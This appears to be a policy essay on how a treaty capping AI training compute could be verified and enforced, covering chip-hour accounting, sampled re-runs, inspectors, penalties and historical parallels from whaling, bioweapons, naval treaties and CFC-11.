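An observer on a factory ship could recognise a humpback by sight, but an inspector in a data centre sees the same racks of chips whether they are serving customers or training a banned model. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reviewed ways to tell the difference, assuming that the violator might be a well-funded government. They found that most of the methods needed years of development.

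| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Whether the declared chips are still there | Nobody can see what the chips compute | Ready |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips are working | A determined state can disguise one kind of work as another | Meters exist, but reliable classification doesn't |
| Network limits | That separate groups of chips can't easily train one model together | Each group can still train by itself | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
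| Chip-based records | What a chip did, and when | Someone may tamper with the chip | Needs development |
| Re-running sampled jobs | Whether a logged job matches what ran | Inspectors need the code, data and weights | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Jobs that don't appear in the logs | People may be afraid to talk | Ready |

Resident inspectors would therefore mainly protect the other instruments. They could check that nobody had bypassed a meter, moved a camera or plugged in an extra cable. A site that runs day and night would need inspectors on every shift.

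Power readings are most useful for catching simple lies, such as a log that lists half the chips as idle while the site draws nearly full power. Telling training from inference is much harder, especially if the owner deliberately changes how the chips draw power. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might be able to do it if they could see the code for a while and learn each declared job's power pattern.

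They are more hopeful about network limits. The idea is to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Chips that train one model together have to exchange updates to its weights, while chips that serve customers send out only text. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. If the outside link carries 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, one update takes:

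200 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

A run with 10,000 such updates would spend more than six years on transfers. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to be stricter than this calculation suggests.

The slow link also would not prevent training inside a group. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, 128 H100s could reach the strictest proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days, and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 23 days. The text that a model produces during reinforcement learning would pass through the link as easily as answers to customers. Network limits would suit sites that are supposed to do only inference, but inspectors would still need to check what jobs those sites run.

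### Re-running jobs from the log

A developer can log which chips each job used and how long it took. To check a training job, inspectors start from a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through. They repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, then compare the result with the next saved copy. The two may differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so inspectors have to accept a close match.

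Inspectors who re-run a declared training job also have to time it. A developer could log a real job, claim that it took twice as long as it did, and use the spare hours for something else. The re-run would still reproduce the weights perfectly, so inspectors could detect the false claim only from how long the job took.

The inspectors' aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. One H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run at the cap needs:

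cap ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) chip-hours

Reaching a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so its owner could reach the cap with 0.8% of them. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner would need 79%, which would be very hard to hide in a log. A low cap therefore requires much more accurate accounts of chip use, as well as a search for smaller sites.

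Inspectors can't re-run everything, but a random sample goes a long way. If 2% of entries are false, the chance that 150 random checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log, so 150 would be enough for ten thousand entries or ten million. Inspectors would need about 375 checks to find false entries that make up only 0.8% of the total.

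This arithmetic holds only if the inspected party has no influence over the sample. Soviet officials chose which whales to report to foreigners, and no number of checks on the edited data would have revealed the rest. The developer should therefore seal the log before inspectors draw the sample, for example by giving them a digital fingerprint of it every day. Any later change to an entry would alter the fingerprint.

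Inspectors should also sample chip-hours, by picking random chips at random times, rather than log entries. A developer could split a banned run into five huge jobs in a log of 10,000, and 150 random entries would have only a 7% chance of including any of them. If those five jobs used 2% of the chip-hours, 150 random chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Checks can also fail. If a re-run exposes a false entry only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 300 to get back to 95%. Operators also make honest mistakes. If 2% of entries are wrong by accident, 150 checks will turn up about three. Accidental errors should sometimes overstate the training total and sometimes understate it, so inspectors should worry most when every error understates it.

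### Compute allocation disclosures

AI companies don't yet publish accounts of this kind that outsiders have checked. In November 2026, Lifland proposed regular reports called "verified compute allocation disclosures". Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would verify how each company divides its compute between research and customers. Lifland would like the results to be public but considers the verification more important.

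The auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on both checks. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model in their own research, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the model and that the company isn't getting the same help through its own public service or a competitor's.

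Lifland also argues that delaying large training runs isn't enough if research continues. Better methods would accumulate unused, and progress could jump when the runs resumed. Someone could also steal the methods before then. Accounts of how companies divide their compute would show whether research had slowed.

Lifland claims only medium confidence in these arguments, but the proposal would help prepare for a future treaty. Companies would get used to keeping detailed logs, and auditors would learn how to test them before governments had to rely on the results. The disclosures couldn't replace foreign inspection, because China has no reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company and approved by the American government, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese one. Foreign inspectors would need the right to draw their own samples from the same logs.

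### The cost in secrets

To re-run a training job, inspectors need the developer's code, data and weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in their article "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can see that its rival is complying. But an inspector counting missiles also learns where they are, which would help the rival attack them in a war.

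Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs a level of access that reveals cheating without exposing too much. Sometimes no such level exists, and two states may then go on building weapons even though both would be better off with a limit that each could trust.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applied this to AI in August, beginning with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations, and the Soviet side also had to consider that inspectors might spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground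 tests.

An invented example shows what the extra visits could have bought. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits find at least one test with a probability of:

1 − (15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 60%

Seven visits raise this to about 92%. A country that planned only one test would be caught just 35% of the time, even with seven visits. The difference between three and seven visits was therefore worth arguing about, but neither number guaranteed detection.

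Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing but wouldn't stop either from doing it. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for a controlled visit only if something looked wrong. Even this limited agreement depends on neither side expecting a permanent lead in AI, because a country that thought it was about to gain one would have little reason to warn its rival.

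Daley mainly argues that solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better software for analysing records would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them work out how the other side trains its models, so the other side would want to hand over less. Politicians who opposed the agreement could point to any remaining uncertainty and demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

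Engineers have proposed several ways to reduce this conflict. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. A protective casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. No on-chip meter is good enough for a treaty yet, though.

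Some Nvidia chips already have a secure mode that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government. China would also have to trust hardware that an American company designed. The remaining option is to re-run jobs in a data centre that both sides have built and searched together, and to release only whether each job passed or failed.

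Scher and Thiergart are optimistic partly because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. If inspectors can't trust a chip's own records, they can inspect the data centre in person. But Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse this kind of access, so the lack of secure hardware matters more than it might seem. Fears about commercial and defence secrets had already helped defeat the bioweapons protocol.

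The best approach for now is to begin with the least revealing checks. Power readings and total chip-hours show a rival how big a project is but very little about how it works. If the totals didn't add up, inspectors could see individual job records and re-run jobs in the shared data centre. The random sampling would still have to be continuous, because a careful cheat would make the totals agree.

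Offering a choice of checks also helps to separate real worries about secrecy from excuses. A state that refuses to hand over its code may only want to keep it secret. If it also refuses a sealed test that would reveal only a pass or a fail, the other members have more reason to be suspicious. The Soviet delegates kept raising new conditions for accepting observers, although a count of dead whales would have revealed no military secrets.

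### Choosing, paying and rotating inspectors

The inspectorate should hire its own inspectors and assign them to sites at random. A host state could reject a few inspectors for security reasons, but it should never choose who comes. Inspectors shouldn't come from the host country, or from a country that depends on the host for chips or computing power, as Japan depended on Soviet ships for whale meat.

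American and Chinese inspectors would have a strong motive to catch each other's country cheating, but also to spy. Each team should therefore include one inspector from the rival country and one from a third country without a large AI industry. They would work together on every shift, which would make them harder to distract or bribe. The third-country inspector could handle the most sensitive material alone.

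Inspectors should receive all their pay from the inspectorate, funded by compulsory contributions from members. Under the 1963 whaling agreement, observers were to receive £750 a season from the IWC, but their own governments could add as much as they liked. A compute treaty should forbid such additions. It should also bar inspectors from working for any company they have inspected for several years after the inspection, since the prospect of a well-paid job could influence their findings.

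The 1963 agreement appointed observers for one season at a time. Six months at one site would be a reasonable limit for data centres, with the two inspectors leaving at different times so that one always knows the equipment. Shorter stays would prevent friendships but leave inspectors too little time to learn what normal activity looks like.

Under the same agreement, observers had to show their reports to the ship's master and the national inspector, who could attach comments before the reports reached the IWC. Data centre inspectors should send their readings and findings straight to the inspectorate, and the host can add comments afterwards.

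## Responding to a suspected violation in time

Inspectors can stop a banned training run only if someone acts on their findings before the run ends. Violations of the older treaties became public too late for anyone to stop them. Soviet whalers began falsifying their catches in 1948. The fraud became public in November 1993, when President Yeltsin's science adviser, Alexei Yablokov, described it to 1,500 marine mammal scientists in Texas, according to the foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008). The last Soviet whaling fleet had stopped hunting six years earlier. After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the Soviet bioweapons programme continued for 17 years before Russia admitted to it.

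### How long a violation takes

A site with 1,000 H100s needs about 29 days to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a site with 10,000 needs about three. The owner can then copy the finished model almost at once. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, and a one-gigabit connection carries 125 megabytes a second:

200 × 10⁹ ÷ (125 × 10⁶) = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

After that, inspectors can't be sure of finding every copy.

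The table uses the example of a training run on 1,000 chips that another state notices after a week. It compares the deadlines in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with those for complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention, as described by UN Library Geneva.

| Day | Share of the cap used | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | A state raises its concern | A state requests a meeting |
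| 12 | 41% | Deadline for the accused state to explain | – |
| 13 | 45% | Council approves an inspection, if it needs only a day | – |
| 14 | 48% | Inspectors must have access | – |
| 29 | 100% | – | – |
| 37 | Run finished | – | Deadline for a preparatory meeting |
| 67 | Run finished | – | Deadline for the formal meeting |

In this case the inspectors arrive in time, but the draft's article on inspections sets no deadline for the council's decision. With 10,000 chips, the run would end before the accused state had to explain itself. A state can request an inspection immediately, without waiting for that explanation, but inspectors would still have less than a day to spare even if the alarm was raised just as the run began.

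### How the older treaties handle complaints

The International Whaling Commission takes most decisions by simple majority and changes the Schedule, which contains its whaling rules, by a three-quarters vote, but it leaves punishment to each whaler's own government. Article IX of the whaling convention also forbids paying crews bonuses for killing protected whales, but Soviet crews earned bonuses on catches that included thousands of protected whales.

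A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can call a consultative meeting, which works by consensus, or complain to the UN Security Council. The Council needs nine of its 15 votes to open an investigation, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

Cuba called the first consultative meeting in 1997. It blamed an outbreak of a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, on an American anti-narcotics plane that had crossed the island on 21 October 1996. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), Cuba made a formal accusation in April 1997 and asked for the meeting at the end of June. Delegates met for three days in August, ten months after the flight.

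The delegates heard statements from both governments but sent nobody to examine the fields. According to a radio report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman, British diplomat Ian Soutar, said that the plane had flown and the insects had come, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between the two. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) shows that delegates disagreed about whether they had finished, since some thought questions remained while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. Soutar had until the end of December to consult further, and the case ended without a finding.

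Russia called the second meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine, to accuse Ukraine and the United States of military work in Ukrainian laboratories. Its evidence included an American patent and a drone that could carry spraying equipment. The meeting took place that September, and 89 of the 185 parties attended, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*. Eight states thought Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, 42 rejected the allegations, and none joined Russia in alleging a breach. Delegates reached no consensus on the outcome, according to the final report (United Nations, 2022).

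Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, which no state had done before. It proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, so the accuser and one of the accused would both have been investigators. On 2 November, 126 days after Russia requested the consultative meeting, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained.

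Members' explanations in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) show that they had no agreed standard of proof. Norway sought "probable cause", Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", and the United Arab Emirates noted that the Council had never agreed on what should trigger an investigation.

The Council was probably right to refuse, since Russia's evidence had convinced almost nobody. But a permanent member that had violated the convention could also veto an investigation of itself. Because the convention has no inspectors, no independent body could clear the United States and Ukraine, and Russia soon pressed its claims again at the convention's review conference.

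Evidence is also lost when an investigation is delayed. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use in Laos and Cambodia, but two UN expert groups reached no firm conclusion. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, concludes from this case that investigators need to arrive soon after an alleged attack and have full access to the sites and victims.

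### What insiders risk

Soviet whale biologists knew the true catches, but they had to sign statements for the KGB promising never to release their data, according to Science (2009). Dmitry Tormosov smuggled his records out of a ministry laboratory one page at a time and hid them in his potato cellar. Yuri Mikhalev gave copies to colleagues elsewhere and lost his research job after complaining loudly about the false figures.

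Alfred Berzin, who ran a marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, condemned the illegal whaling in official reports, which the authorities stamped secret. He also served as a whaling expert for the regional censor and did his best to prevent leaks. In his memoir, Berzin writes that he always acted lawfully and never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep secret. A confidential hotline might not have persuaded him to talk, so a treaty has to make disclosure legal as well as safe for people like him.

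The draft by Scher and colleagues protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families if they report a suspected breach in good faith. Members may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements can't be enforced against them. They can report anonymously, and members must offer them asylum and travel documents. The draft doesn't set a cash reward. According to its commentary, payments might bring in more reports, but governments could see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

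Existing laws offer whistleblowers less. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law provides rewards for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, but only for information about breaches of securities law.

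These laws also do little to protect someone who reveals a government's own classified project, and the EU rules leave national secrecy laws in place. Members of a compute treaty should therefore write an exception into their secrecy laws for reports to the inspectorate. The exception could cover the location of chips and the size of a run but not training methods, which would make it easier for defence ministries to accept. A reward is also worth offering, because an AI researcher who reports a violation may lose a very large salary. The inspectorate should pay it only after confirming the report, to discourage invented ones.

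### Who can demand an inspection

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the Executive Council to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority of its 15-member council. Both drafts give the accused state 24 hours to admit inspectors, and in the meantime officials from other states may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would not stop someone from sending a model out over a cable, so the site should also have to disconnect from outside networks at once.

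Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is a public accusation. A compute treaty should copy the voting rule but let the inspectorate start inspections itself, so that no government has to accuse another.

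Making inspections easier to obtain also makes them easier to misuse. Both drafts allow at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, but a cheating state's allies could use up that limit with harmless requests. Each requesting state should have its own limit, and inspections started by the inspectorate should not count towards it.

### What should count as proof

More serious responses should require stronger evidence. A meter reading outside its limits is enough to pause a training run for a day, and a credible tip is enough for an inspection. Before a state is penalized, inspectors should have to show that a breach is much more likely than not, and the state should have a chance to reply.

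*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti expects that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that it is safe. Developers should bear the burden when the question is whether to pause, because they have the records and the regulator has little time, but the inspectorate should have to make the case for a penalty.

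### Automatic halts and false alarms

Whaling once had a nearly automatic halt. A statistics bureau in Norway added up the catches that Antarctic fleets reported and told the fleets to stop when the total reached the limit. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that Soviet fleets over-reported some species to end the season early, then kept hunting without competitors nearby. Ivashchenko and Clapham briefly examined the catch data and found little support for this. Still, parties could manipulate a halt that depends on their own reports in this way, so a compute treaty should rely on sealed instruments.

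The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already requires or allows halts in several cases. A member that discovers a training run above the compute limit must stop and report it. The agency can pause an approved run that shows worrying abilities, and owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Most of these measures still require an official to decide first.

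Suppose a hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s is allowed only to serve customers. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, its power use rises to its maximum and stays there, and its chips start exchanging far more data than serving customers requires. If this is a banned training run, it will reach 10²⁴ FLOP late on Wednesday, but a state that complained on Monday might not get an explanation until Saturday.

Under an automatic rule, the site would have to freeze the chips once both readings had been abnormal for an hour. By then the run could have used at most:

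10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ × 1,000 = 1.44 × 10²² FLOP

That is 1.4% of the cap. Resident inspectors would then check the logs and re-run part of the job. If the cause was innocent, the site could restart from its last saved state. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a full day's halt would cost $480,000, which the inspectorate should repay.

The main danger is that such halts become routine. Suppose there are 400 sites like this one, and each instrument gives a false reading on one day in 730. If one abnormal reading from either instrument were enough, there would be 400 false halts a year, costing $192 million, and operators would soon treat alarms as a nuisance. If two independent instruments had to agree on the same day, the yearly number would be:

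400 × 365 ÷ 730² ≈ 0.27

That is about one false halt every four years. The true number would be higher, because a single power failure can upset both instruments. A cheat could also disable one meter so that the two can't agree, so a lost signal has to count as an abnormal reading. And a hostile state could tamper with the instruments to shut down a rival's data centres. An automatic halt should therefore expire after 72 hours unless inspectors find a reason to extend it, and hospitals and emergency services should have a backup at another site.

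### Penalties and the illegal model

Both drafts let the council order extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Neither draft matches penalties to breaches, and under the one by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself. Fixed penalties would leave less to bargain over. The table shows a possible scale of penalties.

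| Event | Immediate response | Penalty once inspectors confirm a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An approved run exceeds its allowance | Stop the run | Deduct twice the excess from the developer's next allowance |
| A run exceeds the cap | Stop the run and seal the weights | Confiscate the model and the chips used |
| Inspectors find an undeclared cluster | Seal the site | Confiscate the chips and inspect the owner's other sites |
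| A state refuses access for 24 hours | Members stop selling it chips and cloud services | Continue until inspectors finish their work |

The last penalty would have little effect on a country that makes its own advanced chips, but a fixed scale of penalties would at least make it harder for other members to ignore a violation.

The penalties in both drafts cover hardware but not the trained model, which is usually what the violator wanted. If the developer can keep the model, a fine is just part of the cost of training. Forced deletion has a precedent from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But the company had to confirm the deletion itself, which would not be good enough here.

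Deleting the model immediately would also destroy evidence. The inspectorate should first seal the weights at the site, measure what the model can do and record a fingerprint so that inspectors can recognise copies elsewhere. It should delete the weights after any appeal, within perhaps 60 days, because a sealed model could still be stolen. The ban should also cover copies, models built from the same weights and training on the model's outputs. Developers should have to repay any income from the model, and staff should lose any bonus for training it, just as whalers were supposed to lose bonuses for illegal catches under Article IX of the whaling convention.

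### The clauses on force

Under Article XII of both drafts, any member with credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" against it, even if it is outside the treaty. These actions range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state taking them must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action only after it has been taken.

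Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force anyway if they feel threatened enough, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing down the rules for using force should strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to recognise. They stress that strikes should be narrow and come after diplomacy has failed.

The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to describe training a model as an armed attack. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, and a treaty can't remove the rights of states that never joined it.

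The drafts' standard of evidence is also weak. Both require "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before an attack, which is hardly a higher standard. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also presumes that any unauthorised run over its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An illegal run costing about a million dollars could therefore meet part of the test for military action, although the action would still have to be proportionate. The growth medium that Iraq could not account for was also credible evidence of a kind, but no stockpile of biological weapons was found after the 2003 invasion.

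Deterrence would also be weakest against countries with nuclear weapons, where it matters most, because few governments would bomb a data centre in one. A treaty could keep the restrictions on force, such as the ban on occupying territory, without giving members advance permission to use it. A state that felt it had to attack would then need to justify the attack under the UN Charter, as it would today.

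## How closely these cases resemble AI training

### How well the bans worked

The three bans were more effective than all this evasion suggests. Between the 1985/86 season and 2022, whalers reported killing about 49,000 whales outside subsistence hunts, or roughly 1,300 a year. Two Soviet fleets had killed half that total in humpbacks alone in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The moratorium doesn't explain all of the decline, though, because overhunting had already driven most whaling countries out of the Antarctic.

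The other two bans also have a fairly good record. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. No state admits to having biological weapons, and governments suspect only a few of the convention's 189 parties, such as Russia and North Korea, of developing them. But governments may not know about every programme, and the Soviet one stayed largely secret for more than 14 years.

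Low demand might explain this record better than the rules do. Norway's objection lets it kill as many minke whales as it likes, yet it kills only a few hundred a year. Japan has set its own quotas since 2019, and by 2020 its catch had fallen by half, although it had also given up hunting in the Antarctic. American officials doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed biological ones. Cloning offers would-be parents little and carries a high risk of miscarriage and deformity. If the bans held mainly because few people wanted to break them, they are a poor guide to limits on AI, where demand for computing power is growing fast.

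The Soviet cases are the best evidence that a state with its own reasons to cheat may do so even when demand elsewhere is weak. Soviet whalers earned bonuses even for carcasses they threw overboard, and the Soviet government built a huge bioweapons programme although American officials thought such weapons nearly useless.

Rules can also reduce demand. Japan's 1979 ban on importing whale meat from non-members took away the *Sierra*'s main market, and the threat of losing fishing rights made Japan withdraw its objection to the moratorium. Low demand and technical difficulty probably explain most of the record on cloning but less of the record on whaling, where governments changed course soon after a market closed or a penalty became likely. A compute cap would face strong demand from the start, so it would depend much more on inspection and penalties.

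### Five differences that matter

| Point of comparison | The older bans | AI training | Effect on a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cheating | Meat and bonuses, a weapon of doubtful value, or a single child | A model that could bring a large commercial or military lead | Much harder to keep |
| Visibility | Whaling ships were easy to see; weapons laboratories and clinics could pass for ordinary ones | Large data centres are easy to see, but their calculations aren't, and small sites are hard to find | Easier for large runs, harder for small ones |
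| Number of capable actors | A few whaling fleets, but many states and laboratories with the necessary biology | Very few at the frontier, many near the lowest proposed caps | Easier if the cap is high |
| Scarce equipment | Factory ships for whaling, mostly ordinary supplies for the biology | Thousands of advanced chips from a few manufacturers | Easier, for now |
| Undoing a breach | Whale stocks may regrow and states can destroy weapons, but nobody can undo a birth | Anyone with access can copy a finished model in minutes | Harder |

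The payoff is the most worrying difference. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of stopping a banned run before the violator gains anything from it. A state that cares only about its own advantage will cheat if:

(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × penalty

To deter cheating, the penalty must be as large as the gain if the chance of early detection is 50%, but only one-ninth as large if the chance is 90%. No plausible sanction on the United States or China would match the value of a decisive lead in AI, so a high chance of early detection matters more than a severe punishment.

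The gain from cheating also depends on what governments believe about the danger. A government that expects a very capable model to escape its control would gain little by training one in secret. Whaling companies had no comparable reason to obey their quotas, because breaking them made the companies richer and harmed mainly the whales. Governments that don't share the fear behind the compute cap would also lack this reason to comply.

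Sources also disagree about how many countries could break a cap. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow AI development without an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" even though export controls leave them with far less computing power. The essay's argument is weaker for a low cap, because many companies could afford to break the strictest proposed limit, and more could as chips became cheaper.

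The best reason to think a compute cap could work better than the bioweapons ban is that AI training depends on scarce equipment. Iraq decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium, but a country cut off from advanced chips can't replace them nearly as easily. This advantage will shrink as China expands chip production.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In February 1922, the world's main naval powers agreed to numerical limits on battleships, which were expensive and militarily important. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to prevent a race to build them. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, Britain and the United States could each have a total of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new battleship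 could displace no more than 35,000 tons.

The negotiators expected relabeling, so they limited aircraft carriers to ten 8-inch guns to prevent anyone from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier. They also had to decide how to weigh a ship. American ships carried more fuel because they had to cross the Pacific, so the United States objected to counting fuel. The resulting "standard displacement" included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and spare boiler water. No ship sailed in that condition, so a foreign observer who estimated a ship's weight still had to guess how much fuel to subtract.

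The United States interpreted the tonnage limits generously for its own aircraft carriers. The treaty, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), capped most carriers at 27,000 tons but let each country build two of up to 33,000. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the Americans converted from unfinished battlecruisers, displaced 36,000 tons. The navy argued that a separate allowance of 3,000 tons, meant for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack, covered the difference.

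Japan cheated much more extensively, probably most of all with its *Mogami*-class cruisers. Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by understating how deep its ships sat in the water, but that a larger excess would be increasingly obvious. For a battleship at the limit, 30% would be 10,500 tons.

A 30% excess would matter less under a compute cap. If training efficiency triples annually, exceeding the cap by 30% is worth:

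ln 1.3 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.24 years

That is about three months of ordinary progress, so inspectors should worry less about slightly understated totals than about hidden training runs many times larger than the cap.

The 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the total tonnage of cruisers, and navies soon began building new cruisers to that maximum as standard. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that arms control typically shifts competition into areas an agreement doesn't control. The 1930 London treaty closed part of this gap by limiting the total tonnage of smaller ships, but it kept the 1922 method of measuring surface ships (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

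Even so, the treaties slowed the race and saved money, and Naval Gazing (2019) argues that it is unfair to call them ineffective. Japan had good reason to sign, because its economy was only 18% the size of America's but it was allowed 60% of America's battleship tonnage, far more than it could have sustained in an open race. A cap on individual training runs could appeal to China for a similar reason. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, yet both countries would face the same limit. American opponents of a cap would probably raise this as an objection.

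The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan walked out of talks on a new treaty. A government that wanted to exceed them still needed years to build a battleship, which gave its rivals time to respond. A large data centre could exceed the strictest proposed compute cap within days.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

Manufacturers made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol therefore required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries must report their production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

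Scientists can check those reports against the air. CFC-11 stays there for decades and spreads around the world, while sunlight slowly destroys it high in the atmosphere. Researchers can therefore estimate the world's emissions from a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Suppose, in round numbers, that sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes of the gas in a year but the amount in the air falls by only 30,000 tonnes. Emissions must then have been 70,000 tonnes. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigeration equipment still leak the gas, but those leaks should have been falling.

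*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year since 2012. Changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of the apparent rise. The rest did not seem to come from old equipment, which suggested that someone was making the gas again.

Other researchers then traced the emissions using wind records and measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where stations detect pollution arriving from the Asian mainland. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* attributes at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency based on investigations on the ground, presents evidence that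 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11, and says company executives described this as common practice.

The Chinese government responded with a crackdown, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. A factsheet from the US agency NOAA (2021) gives the emissions before, during and after the breach, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
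| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions of two related chemicals, one used to make CFC-11 and the other usually made alongside it, rose and fell in eastern China at about the same time. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) concluded in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of timely reporting and action in China.

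The measurements worked much like UNSCOM's accounting of Iraqi growth medium, except that the suspected country supplied none of the figures. Two separate networks with 13 remote sites recorded the same change. No government had to admit inspectors or reveal its intelligence sources, and China could not stop the gas from drifting to South Korea and Japan. Scientists could also publish their data, so settling the dispute didn't depend on one government trusting another.

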